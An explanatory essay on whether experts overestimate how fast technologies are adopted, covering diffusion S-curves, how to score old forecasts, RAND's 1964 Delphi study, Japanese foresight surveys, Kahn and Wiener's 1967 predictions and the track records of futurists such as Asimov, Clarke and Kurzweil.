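# Do technologists overestimate how fast societies adopt new technology?

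## What a speed bias is and how it can be measured

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what a technology will do and when. A familiar complaint is that the people who know a technology best expect it to spread sooner than it does. If the complaint is right, those people have a speed bias, a consistent tendency to predict that events will happen sooner than they do. Anyone who makes many forecasts will predict some events too early and others too late, so only a lean in one direction across a large number of forecasts amounts to a bias.

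One way to test for a speed bias is to collect old forecasts and subtract the predicted dates from the dates the events happened. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as the event.

### The stages of a forecast

A 1990 forecast of "flying cars by 2010" could mean several things. The weakest reading is that an engineer gets one off the ground by then. It could also mean that a company has them on sale, or that half the households with a use for one own one. The most ambitious reading is that flying cars change something economists measure, such as commuting times or the output of the transport industry. Decades can separate these events, and some may never happen. Mullins (2018) used the same example in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because developers had built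 some, but the forecast that they would be commonplace by then failed.

A capability forecast predicts when a technology will be able to do something. An adoption forecast predicts when it will reach a certain share of people, firms or tasks. An impact forecast predicts when that use will change output, jobs, prices or habits. A product's launch falls between capability and adoption, because the product works well enough for someone to charge for it but may have no buyers.

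A forecaster can be right about one stage and badly wrong about the next. The economist Shane Greenstein gives an example in *Amara's Law*, a 2026 Digitopoly column. The MP3 format shrank music files drastically while keeping the sound acceptable, so songs could travel over networks. The file-sharing service Napster then showed that listeners wanted this. But record labels had no licensing arrangements for it, the law was unsettled, and there was no workable way to pay. Apple's iPod and iTunes later relied on another format, AAC, whose patent holders had pooled their rights under standard terms, and subscription streaming came after that. A forecaster in the 1990s who predicted that music would move over the internet was right about the capability, but would have been wrong to expect the music business to reorganise itself around it within a few years.

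Greenstein argues that speed bias arises because designers know their technology but misjudge demand. Before using a new tool, an organisation has to buy it, check that it is compatible with existing systems, train staff and get them to change their habits. Buyers may also want the tool for reasons that have little to do with what it does best. Dentists adopted VideaHealth's software for finding cavities in X-rays partly because it drew coloured overlays that they could show to reluctant patients. If Greenstein is right, speed bias should be small in capability forecasts and larger in forecasts of adoption and impact. However, his evidence is a set of well-chosen anecdotes, and anecdotes about delay are easy to find.

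Adoption can be measured by its lag, the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given place or group, or by its intensity, how much adopters use the technology. The two can move in different directions. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, reports that adoption lags have shortened more sharply in developing economies than in advanced ones, while intensity of use has diverged between countries, with some convergence for recent technologies. A survey that counts anyone who has tried a tool once will therefore date the tool's adoption much earlier than a measure of hours of use will.

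### The S-curve

Economists call the spread of a technology among its possible users diffusion, and it has a usual shape: slow, then fast, then level. Griliches (1960) found it in hybrid corn and in farm machinery such as combines and pickup balers, and noted similar patterns in doctors' use of new drugs. He summed up each case in three numbers: when diffusion began, how fast it went and where it stopped. The standard formula for such a curve, the logistic, also has three:

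share(t) = S / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

Here S is the ceiling, the share of possible users who will ever adopt. The growth rate k sets the steepness, and t0 is the year when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Setting share(t) equal to pS and solving for t gives t = t0 + ln(p / (1 - p)) / k, the year when adoption reaches a fraction p of the ceiling. The logarithm is -ln 9 at p = 0.1, zero at p = 0.5, and ln 9 at p = 0.9. So going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes ln 9 / k years, or about 2.2 / k, and going from 10% to 90% takes twice that. With k = 0.22, these take about 10 and 20 years.

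The early part of the curve takes longer than most people expect. Going from 1% to 10% takes ln 11 / k years, which at the same k is almost eleven years, longer than the climb from 10% to 50%. A forecaster who sees a product at 1% growing fast in percentage terms can be right about the growth rate and still underestimate how long it will take to become common.

The ceiling matters as much. Suppose someone forecasts that half of all households will adopt a technology. If the ceiling is 60% of households, the forecast level is five sixths of the ceiling, and at k = 0.22 the curve reaches it about seven years after its midpoint. If the ceiling is 40%, the curve never reaches it.

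Even "take-off" has no natural date. In *The ‘b’s’ Knees*, a 2026 note on the logistic curve, Levinson compared several common rules for where rapid growth begins and showed that each amounts to picking a percentage of the ceiling. One popular rule puts take-off at 10% and another, based on the curve's third derivative, puts it at about 21%. At a growth rate of k = 0.22 per year, those points are four years apart, so the same forecast of take-off can be exactly right under one rule and four years off under the other.

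The formula is fairly reliable for technologies that have finished spreading. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) compared 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their curves were very similar. Forecasts that started when a technology had reached only 5% diffusion were typically within a factor of two. The best-fitting curve was an asymmetric relative of the logistic, so the two halves are only approximately equal. Because the database holds only mature technologies, it gives no estimate of how often a young product stalls and never spreads widely.

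Curves fitted while a technology is still spreading are less reliable. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) showed that standard methods tend to put the ceiling too low, and that the error can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible. Forecasters who extrapolate this way will tend to expect too little adoption, which is the opposite of the error technologists are accused of. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) warns against overconfident fits in a technology's early phase and treats S-curves as empirical regularities, not as laws or causes.

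### Scoring old forecasts

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true on time. Mullins counted a forecast as on time if the event fell within 30% of the forecast interval on either side of the forecast date, so longer-range forecasts get a wider margin. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has an interval of ten years and a margin of three, so it succeeds if the event comes between 1997 and 2003. A forecast made in 1970 for 2000 has a margin of nine years, so it succeeds if the event comes between 1991 and 2009. Where a forecaster gave an explicit range, Mullins used that range instead.

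The wide margin makes long forecasts easier to get right by luck. To estimate how much easier, Mullins assumed that the event was equally likely to fall in any year of a 59-year span. The seven-year window around a ten-year forecast covers 12% of that span, and the nineteen-year window around a thirty-year forecast covers 32%. Averaged over forecasts of one to 36 years, a blind guess would be right 21% of the time. This overstates the odds, since it assumes that the event will happen at some point.

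Scorers also have to turn ordinary language into dates and commitments. In Mullins's lexicon, "soon" means one to five years, "may" and "could" disqualify a statement as a forecast, and "likely" and "probably" count as saying that the event will happen. The last rule is harsh on careful people, because someone who says "probably" to mean 70% will be marked wrong three times in ten even if they judge odds perfectly.

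A low hit rate is not evidence of a speed bias, because an event that comes ten years before its forecast date is as much a miss as one that comes ten years after. Measuring the bias requires the signed timing error, which is the actual year minus the forecast year. If a forecaster said 1990 and the event came in 1987, the error is -3, and the forecast was too cautious. If the event came in 1996, the error is +6, and the forecast was too early. A speed bias would appear as a positive average error over many forecasts. The average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, measures accuracy rather than bias. If a group's forecasts are all ten years off, half in each direction, the group has no speed bias but very little skill.

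### Forecasts that never come true

The signed timing error is seriously flawed as a measure of speed bias because it can be computed only for events that have happened. An unrealised forecast, one whose event has not occurred by the time of scoring, has no actual year to compare with the predicted one. Mullins scored 435 long-range forecasts but could compute timing errors only for the realised ones.

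A toy example shows how much the mean timing error can mislead when it leaves out events that never happen. Suppose a panel in 1990 forecasts that ten events will happen in 2000. Four happen in 1998 and the other six never happen. The four realised forecasts each have an error of -2 years, so the mean timing error is -2 years and the panel looks too cautious. Yet the panel expected six events that never happened. By the 30% rule, its hit rate is 40%.

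Including the six missing events is better than leaving them out. Someone who scores the panel in 2020 does not know when, if ever, they will happen, but does know that they had not happened by then, so each has an error of at least +20 years. Including those minimum values raises the mean error from -2 years to at least +11.2. The median is at least +20, regardless of when or whether the six events happen. Statisticians call such data censored, and medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive.

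Treating an event that will never happen as merely late is debatable. Some of the six may have been bad ideas rather than slow ones, for example a technology overtaken by a better rival. The safest practice is to report the share of unrealised forecasts beside the timing error and to be suspicious of any average that omits that share.

The flaw is worst for recent forecasts. Someone who scores forecasts for 2000 at the end of that year can find only events that came on time or early, because the late ones have not happened yet. The mean error of the realised forecasts therefore cannot be positive, however much the forecasters overestimated the speed of change.

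### Amara's law

The best-known statement about errors of this kind is Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was an American researcher and president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978. The journalist Matt Ridley writes in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that it is unclear when Amara said this, but that colleagues placed it in the 1960s or 1970s.

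The idea is older than the name "Amara's law". The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, in a 1965 book that Futility Closet quotes, called it a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what a year can bring and underestimate what five or ten can. Bill Gates's version, which the quotation site WIST (2023) traces to the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, compares two years with ten. Amara gave no number of years, which makes the law hard to refute. If a technology still disappoints after fifteen years, a defender can reply that the long run has not arrived.

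A plain speed bias puts every date too early. Amara's law is a different claim, though many people cite it as if it meant that technologists are too optimistic about speed. Under Amara's law, the error changes sign as the forecast looks further ahead, and it concerns the size of an effect, not the date of an event. To see the difference, suppose that adoption follows an S-curve, here a logistic curve with k = 0.22, a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint in year 20. One forecaster draws a straight line that gains 2.5 percentage points a year. Another gets the shape exactly right but puts the whole curve five years too early.

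| Year | Actual share | Straight-line forecast | Right curve, five years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 30 | 90% | 75% | 96% |

The straight-line forecaster overestimates adoption in year 10 and underestimates it in year 30, as Amara's law describes. This forecaster expects the 25% mark five years too soon, the 50% mark on time and the 75% mark five years too late, so the average speed bias is zero. The other forecaster has a pure speed bias, expecting every mark five years too soon, and never underestimates adoption. Their forecasts for year 10 are identical, so we can't tell from early disappointment with a technology which error its enthusiasts made. An average timing error near zero is also no evidence against Amara's law unless the scorer has separated short forecasts from long ones.

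Greenstein attributes the law's early disappointment to friction and its later surprise to accumulation. After 1995, for example, hundreds of thousands of firms and users experimented with the internet and built on one another's successes, producing a result that no single planner could have designed. He traces both errors to a habit of looking at the technology and not at the economy around it. But the two halves of the law do not have to occur together. If friction delays a technology that never benefits from such accumulation, its enthusiasts will have overestimated it in both the short run and the long run.

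## Delphi surveys of experts, from RAND in 1964 to the national surveys of the 1990s

Most of the dates forecast in the 1960s have now passed. The best-known forecasts from that decade come from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the US military. In 1963 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer began asking panels of experts what would happen over the next fifty years, and when. They published the answers in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964).

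RAND's 1964 study used a new technique, the Delphi survey, in which researchers question experts anonymously in several rounds and show them the group's answers between rounds. This was meant to avoid the problems of a meeting, where a forceful speaker can sway the group and people dislike abandoning a position they have taken in public.

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, of whom 35 worked for RAND, seven were RAND consultants, and 40 were outsiders. Gordon (2016) recalls in *The Delphi Method* that the panellists included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart and averaged 14 or 15 replies per round.

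In the science panel's first round, members listed inventions they thought were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer pared the list down to 49 items. In the second round, each panellist spread probabilities over a series of time intervals for every item. Gordon and Helmer used these to work out the year by which each panellist thought the item had an even chance of having happened, and took the median of those years as the panel's forecast. The median for reliable weather forecasts, for example, was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988. In the last two rounds, Gordon and Helmer told the panel where it agreed, asked dissenters for their reasons and passed those reasons on.

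On repeated questions, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank over the rounds to about five eighths of its original width. Some medians also moved a long way. For the widespread use of drugs that change personality, the median date was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item each time and were unsure whether the wording explained the shift. Panellists also had to decide for themselves what counted as widespread use. Gordon and Helmer conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that would develop gradually.

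### What the panels expected

The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened. Gordon and Helmer charted the events in order of their median dates but gave the exact year for only some of them. For the others, the table gives the range between the nearest dated events on either side.

| Forecast | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 | Intelsat's satellites covered the globe in 1969 |
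| Oral contraceptive or other cheap, simple fertility control | 1970 | US regulators approved the pill in 1960 |
| New organs by transplant or prosthesis | 1971–75 | Surgeons transplanted a kidney in 1954 and a human heart in 1967 |
| Automatic translator with correct grammar | 1974–79 | Neural translation systems became fluent from about 2016 |
| Office and service automation displaces 25% of the work force | 1974–79 | Office and service employment grew |
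| X-ray or gamma-ray lasers | 1983–86 | Physicists at Livermore demonstrated an X-ray laser in 1984 |
| Unmanned probes out of the solar system | 1984–90 | Pioneer 10 passed the outermost planet in 1983 |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | No commercial fusion power station exists |
| Primitive artificial life, at least self-replicating molecules | 1986–90 | Chemists made self-replicating molecules from 1986 |
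| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests printed in English | 1990 | Machines able to attempt such tests in general form date from the 2020s |
| Limited control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | Not achieved |
| Commercial ballistic transport around the globe | 2000 | Not achieved |

Some of the laboratory results came almost exactly on time, and the panels were too cautious about a few others. The automation forecasts fared worse. Almost all of the automation panel thought unemployment from automation would be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. But the office automation forecast was about impact, so it depended on machines working, firms buying them and those firms then needing fewer people, all within about fifteen years. Some capability forecasts were also wrong, including those for fusion power and weather control, which failed before anyone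 could adopt them.

The space panel agreed most closely about the near future. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to follow. Their summary of the forecasts for 1984 included a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. The panellists were right that the Moon landing was close, but the programme they extrapolated from ended soon after it.

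Later reviewers sometimes gave the study credit without checking its dates. Gordon counted automated language translation among the forecasts "on target", and so did Bauman (2020) in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short article for RAND. Fluent translation arrived some forty years after the panel's date. A planner who trained fewer translators in 1970 because of the forecast would have made a bad mistake.

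### How the forecasts scored

Mullins, whose scoring rules are described in the previous section, could check 61 of the RAND forecasts and found that 11 (18%) had succeeded. Blind guessing would have succeeded slightly more often, about 21% of the time.

The panellists were much too confident by their own standard, even though their median dates gave each event only even odds of happening by that year. Gordon and Helmer also asked three of the panels for the year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen, and this was typically 1.8 times as far away. An event with even odds in 20 years would be 90% likely in 36. If the uncertainty followed a lognormal distribution, a common model for waiting times, those answers imply that about half of the events should have fallen within Mullins's 30% margin and at least 80% should have happened by 2018, when Mullins scored them. Only 36% had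 happened by then.

The timing errors seem to contradict this. The expert-opinion class contains 61 forecasts, all but one from the RAND study, and Mullins could date 22 of the events. After Mullins dropped three as outliers, the other 19 had come on average 6.3 years earlier than forecast. With the outliers included, the average is 7.5 years early. Judged by these events alone, the experts were too cautious.

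The other 39 forecasts had not come true by 2018. All were for 2000 or earlier, so each was at least 18 years overdue. Including them at 18 years each moves the average error for the whole class from 7.5 years too cautious to at least 8.8 years too optimistic, and the median error is at least 18 years too optimistic. The panels were too cautious about some developments that were nearly ready and far too optimistic about many that were not, but an average of only the realised forecasts leaves out the second group.

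The dated events also look earlier than they should, for two scoring reasons. One is that some forecasts described things that already existed. The panels predicted lightweight, rocket-type weapons for individual soldiers by 1984, but the bazooka had entered service in 1942. This forecast appears to be one of the three outliers, with an error of -42 years. The panels also predicted general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases, and Mullins noted that vaccines against particular diseases had been available since the early 1900s. Mullins suspected that the scorers had misread such forecasts. Gordon's list supports this, because he put "biochemical general immunization" among the big misses. He took the panel to mean a single treatment against infection in general, which nobody has made. The same forecast can therefore be scored as an event that happened decades early or as one that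 never happened.

The other reason is the choice of date. The RAND forecasts that Mullins quotes are dated 1984 and 2000, the years for which Gordon and Helmer drew up their summaries, but the panels' medians were often earlier. The median for general immunisation, for example, was 1994, but Mullins scored it as a forecast for 2000. The effect can be large. The panel expected global satellite communication in 1968, but it also appears in the summary for 1984. The actual system arrived in 1969, a year later than the panel's date and fifteen years earlier than the summary's.

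An event can come earlier than forecast because the forecasters were too optimistic about adoption. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000 and 8 billion in 2100, but the world reached those totals around 1988 and in 2022. The panel's forecast was well below a simple extrapolation of past growth, and it named the acceptance of birth control as one of the main influences on its numbers. Its members agreed far more about when contraceptives would be available than about when people would accept them. They probably overestimated how quickly people would take up birth control, though this is hard to separate from their errors about death rates. If they did, their optimism about adoption led them to forecast population growth that was too slow.

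### The dispute over the method

RAND published the harshest criticism of the Delphi method. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a report for the US Air Force, drew on about 150 studies and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He argued that researchers chose their "experts" unsystematically and that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's. He also argued that panellists gave snap judgements on complex, vaguely worded questions, and that the agreement that emerged between rounds was manipulated group suggestion, not real consensus. He recommended that institutions stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it.

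Two of these points affect how strong the RAND scores are as evidence. If panellists move towards the group's median because they have seen it, the narrowing of their answers does not show that they are accurate. And if a panel shares one mood about the future, its errors are not independent, so 61 forecasts from six panels provide much less evidence than 61 unrelated forecasts would. A few shared assumptions, such as continued spending on space, could explain much of the low success rate.

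But Sackman called the unreliability of Delphi forecasts "suggested, but not proven", because he had judged the method and not checked a large set of outcomes. He did not show that the forecasts tend to put events too early, or even that they are usually wrong. Some experimental evidence also supported the method. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) gave eight groups of about 20 students and graduates a two-round Delphi exercise on events in the near future. The procedure worked at least as well as it had on factual questions with known answers. This supports Delphi as a way of pooling opinions, but students predicting the next few months faced a very different problem from experts predicting when fusion power would arrive.

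Defenders replied to Sackman in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 1975. Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had missed the point, since Delphi's value lay in helping people deliberate, not in establishing facts. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor but objected that bad applications do not discredit the method. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, similarly argued that an inaccurate forecast can still help planners tell genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind. Gordon himself later wrote that a panel's results represent the opinions of that group and that their value lies in the ideas they generate.

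These replies reasonably defend Delphi as a way to organise discussion, but they do not help anyone who wants to use the dates. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes an early check on such dates, in which researchers asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi survey to review their own predictions. The forecasts turned out to be over-optimistic. However, eight years had passed, so the check tested only the short-range forecasts, and many of the contributors judging them had become disillusioned with the project.

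### The national surveys

By the 1990s several governments were running Delphi surveys with many more questions than RAND's, usually to decide which fields of research to support. Japan has the longest record of checking its past forecasts. Its science ministry has surveyed experts about every five years, asking for forecasts up to 30 years ahead. For the ninth survey, in 2009 and 2010, twelve panels reviewed the topics of the first five surveys, which date from 1970 to 1991. NISTEP, the government institute for science and technology policy, reports that the panels sorted the topics into fully realised, partially realised and not realised. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2011) gives the results at about 20 years after each survey.

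| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1970) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The success rate of the five surveys depends on whether partially realised topics count as successes. The institute counts them and puts the overall rate at about 70%, which people often quote as a good record. If only fully realised topics count, the rate never reaches 30% and falls to 10% by the fifth survey. The partial category could plausibly include topics that half worked, or that worked but had few users, so for someone planning around adoption, a partially realised topic may be no better than a failure.

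These scores also show only whether a topic had come true about 20 years later, not whether it came true when the experts forecast. The experts could choose dates up to 30 years ahead, so some unrealised topics were not yet due. The fall from 28% to 10% may reflect a change in the topics rather than growing optimism among Japanese experts. NISTEP notes that the surveys grew much larger and gradually took in more fundamental science, which may have been harder to realise fully than the practical applications in earlier lists. The share of topics at least partially realised shows no such decline, at 64% for the first survey and 68% for the fifth.

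The assessors had to rely on judgement for some topics. In a later look-back at the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, described in the institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), they first searched public sources, then sent experts a questionnaire on the topics that objective evidence could not settle. Experts may be generous when they judge their own field's progress, and a category for partial realization makes that easy.

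### Which experts are the most optimistic

In the German survey of 1993 and the Austrian survey of 1998, respondents rated their own knowledge of each topic. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, found that the higher they rated it, the more optimistic they were. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people who worked in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration about whether innovations would come about, how novel they would be, and whether their country could lead in exploiting them.

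Tichy attributes this to the experts' involvement in their fields and their underestimation of the problems of realisation and diffusion. The experts were also more optimistic about organisational innovations and the least pioneering innovations, where the obstacle was more likely to be getting organisations to change. That fits Greenstein's explanation of speed bias from the previous section. If top experts had mainly misjudged the science, they should have been most optimistic about the most pioneering innovations.

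Tichy wrote only four years after the Austrian survey and nine years after the German one, too soon to check most long-range forecasts against outcomes. The study therefore mainly shows that top experts were more optimistic than their less specialised colleagues. Failed forecasts elsewhere, as in the RAND study, suggest that the less optimistic group was nearer the truth. Self-rating may pick out confident people as well as knowledgeable ones, and confident people may give earlier dates. Tichy nevertheless considers self-rating a suitable way to select experts, and recommends panels that mix top specialists with people of different grades, knowledge and employers.

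A panel of the most knowledgeable people will tend to produce earlier dates than a broader one, and discussion between rounds will not correct this if the panelists all share the same optimism. Giving more weight to the experts who know a topic best, an obvious way to improve a forecast, could therefore worsen a bias toward early dates.

### Asking for a level of adoption

Adoption forecasts would be easier to make and to score if the question specified a level of adoption, such as 30% of potential users. RAND's panellists had to decide for themselves what "widespread" or "economically useful" meant. With a specified level, all panellists would be estimating when adoption would reach the same stage, and they might also think harder about who the users would be and why they would pay.

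Even then, a good score would need careful reading. Suppose a panel made 18 forecasts that a development would reach 30% adoption by a certain year, and 13 came true on time. That is 72%, but with so few forecasts, a method with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to 90% could plausibly produce the same result. The success rate also doesn't show whether the other five forecasts were too early or too late. If all five were too early, the panel would have a good hit rate but still tend to overestimate the speed of adoption.

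## Herman Kahn's 1967 forecasts for the year 2000 and other futurists

While RAND was polling experts, some writers made forecasts under their own names. The most prominent was Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, in 1961. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of the institute's work. Most of the book consists of scenarios that they did not call likely, but it also lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century.

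### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

Kahn and Wiener wrote that, for each of their 100 items, one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, "usually long before". They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. The simplest reading is that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to happen.

Muehlhauser (2016) also considered a milder reading in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, an article for Open Philanthropy. Kahn and Wiener may have meant that 90 to 95 of the items had a great likelihood of happening, where "great" meant something like 65 to 90%. They should then have expected about 59 to 86 of the items they agreed with to come true.

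Muehlhauser prefers the stronger reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every item on the main list was likelier than every item on the second, each of the 100 had a probability above 83%. But Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that the second list was less likely on the whole, in which case the two lists' probabilities could overlap.

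They also wrote that the book did not try to predict "any particular aspect of the future". Muehlhauser takes this disclaimer to cover the scenarios but not the list, which is reasonable, since a list headed "very likely" is most naturally read as a set of predictions.

### What eight judges made of the list

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people from industry and universities to grade the 100 items independently on a five-point scale. The grades were 1 ("Bingo") for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 ("Okay") for a good one that had come true, 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops"), and 5 ("What?") for one that left the judge wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the items had an average grade of 2 or lower and were counted as accurate.

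That rule is strict, since an item failed even if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, for an average of 2.125.

The four best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and a wide range of uses for lasers and masers, their microwave counterparts. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, using nuclear explosives for jobs such as excavation and mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

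Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes the difference to the sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communication already had in 1967. Falling costs let more people experiment, and their contributions kept the trends going.

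The economist John Kay, who reread the Hudson Institute's forecasts at the end of the 1990s, noticed the same split. The institute had foreseen fax machines, real-time banking and perhaps even pocket phones, but few of its forecasts for transport, energy or daily life had come true. Kay's explanation, that transport also had a strong trend in the 1960s, makes Albright's advice harder to follow. People normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner in 1939 and by six-hour flight in 1969, but the service hardly changed over the next thirty years. Several technologies were improving quickly in 1967, so a forecaster could not simply pick the ones with a rising trend. Albright's condition that costs must also keep falling may distinguish computers from supersonic jets, but it is easier to apply in hindsight.

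The 80% figure also doesn't account for developments missing from the list, because the judges graded only the forecasts on it. Kahn and Wiener expected people to use terminals connected to a large central computer, and they missed the personal computer.

### Why the failures failed

The worst-rated forecasts failed for different reasons. The forecast that people would hibernate for months failed because nobody knows how to make that happen. Missile defence exists, but it is not cheap, partly because an attacker can add warheads and decoys.

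Nuclear excavation, by contrast, worked. An American test in 1962 dug a crater about 100 metres deep, and the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. The United States abandoned its programme in the 1970s, after worries about radioactivity and doubts about the economics. The capability existed before *The Year 2000* came out, but it never attracted a large number of users.

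Several other items on the list were possible, but there was little demand for them. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but tickets were expensive and airlines bought very few of the planes. In 1993 Russian engineers unfolded a mirror in orbit that swept a patch of sunlight across Europe, a small version of the artificial moons that Kahn and Wiener had expected to light large areas at night. Automated grocery stores were feasible too, Kay wrote, "but we don't want them". That judgement may have been premature, since self-service checkouts spread through supermarkets in the following decade.

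Some of the forecasts that Kay listed as failures were only early. The institute had forecast battery-powered vehicles and fairly effective control of appetite and weight. Electric cars made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024, and American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021. The forecasts allowed 33 years for developments that took more than 50.

### Other counts of the same forecasts

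Two other graders reached very different totals. The futurist Andy Hines graded the 100 items by himself and tried to be strict. The Finnish science journalist Kalevi Rantanen (2007) made a rough count.

| Grader | Forecasts graded | Hits | What counted as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | about 45% | An average grade of 2 or lower from eight judges |
| Hines | 100 | 49%, with another 25% close | Clearly happened by 2000, in one person's judgement |
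| Rantanen | 100 | about 20% | Happened, with unclear cases counted against the forecast |

Much of the spread comes from how the graders treated partial successes. Rantanen counted the laser forecast as a failure because people use lasers less than Kahn and Wiener predicted, but Albright's judges ranked it among the four best. Kahn and Wiener had predicted "multiple" applications, from measuring and welding to power transmission, so the grade depends on whether the grader requires several of these uses or all of them.

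### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky wanted to answer critics of long-range AI forecasts, who doubted that anyone could predict events decades ahead. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for science fiction rather than forecasting.

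Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and gave each prediction 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. Karnofsky looked at predictions at least 30 years ahead and left out the ambiguous ones. Of those that remained, Clarke got 47% right, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%. If the ambiguous predictions count as failures, the figures drop to 40%, 35% and 28%.

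Arb also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting one set from the other in Karnofsky's figures gives a large difference.

| Writer | Right about capability | Right about economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

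All three writers did worse when their predictions depended on people's behaviour. Wise (1976) found a similar pattern in older American predictions. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* compared them with outcomes and found that predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. This fits the view that forecasters understand technology better than they understand its users. But the division between capability and behaviour is rough. Arb classed Clarke's prediction that aquaculture would feed a growing world as one about capability, although it depends just as much on farmers and diets.

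Karnofsky concluded that the record was "mediocre" but far from hopeless. Gavin Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, gave Arb's view that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky says there is no clear benchmark for a good score, because the score depends on how hard the predictions were. For example, Clarke's 1986 prediction that nearly every American home would have a video player by 2019 counts as a hit, but Arb rated it as no more than the expert consensus of the time. Of the predictions Arb rated as difficult, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17.

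The grades are open to argument. In 1949, eight years before the first satellite, Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The grader took this to mean mass travel, because the passage describes old people retiring to the Moon, and marked it wrong. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, by Jonny Spicer of Sage, describes an attempt to repeat the scoring of one Asimov article with a language model. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions it could match with Arb's, and its scores were generally harsher.

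### Luu's much lower scores

The software engineer Dan Luu graded predictions by the futurists on a Wikipedia list, judging them as written. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predictions about computing, scored 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Others on the list made predictions too vague or too distant to grade properly.

Kurzweil's accuracy score depends heavily on who grades him. Admirers credit him with 86%, while Luu got 7% from the Wikipedia list of predictions that one admirer had cited. Karnofsky relies on separate assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true as were false. The predictions for 2019 were false almost three times as often as they were true. Karnofsky calls this record somewhere between mediocre and fine, and "too aggressive overall".

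Luu objects to counting a prediction as correct when it only vaguely resembles what happened. A futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise, and few readers will check the other 480. Luu also found that some of Dixon's predictions were right for the wrong reasons. For example, Dixon predicted online backup because copying a hard disk would take thousands of floppies, but larger portable disks already existed.

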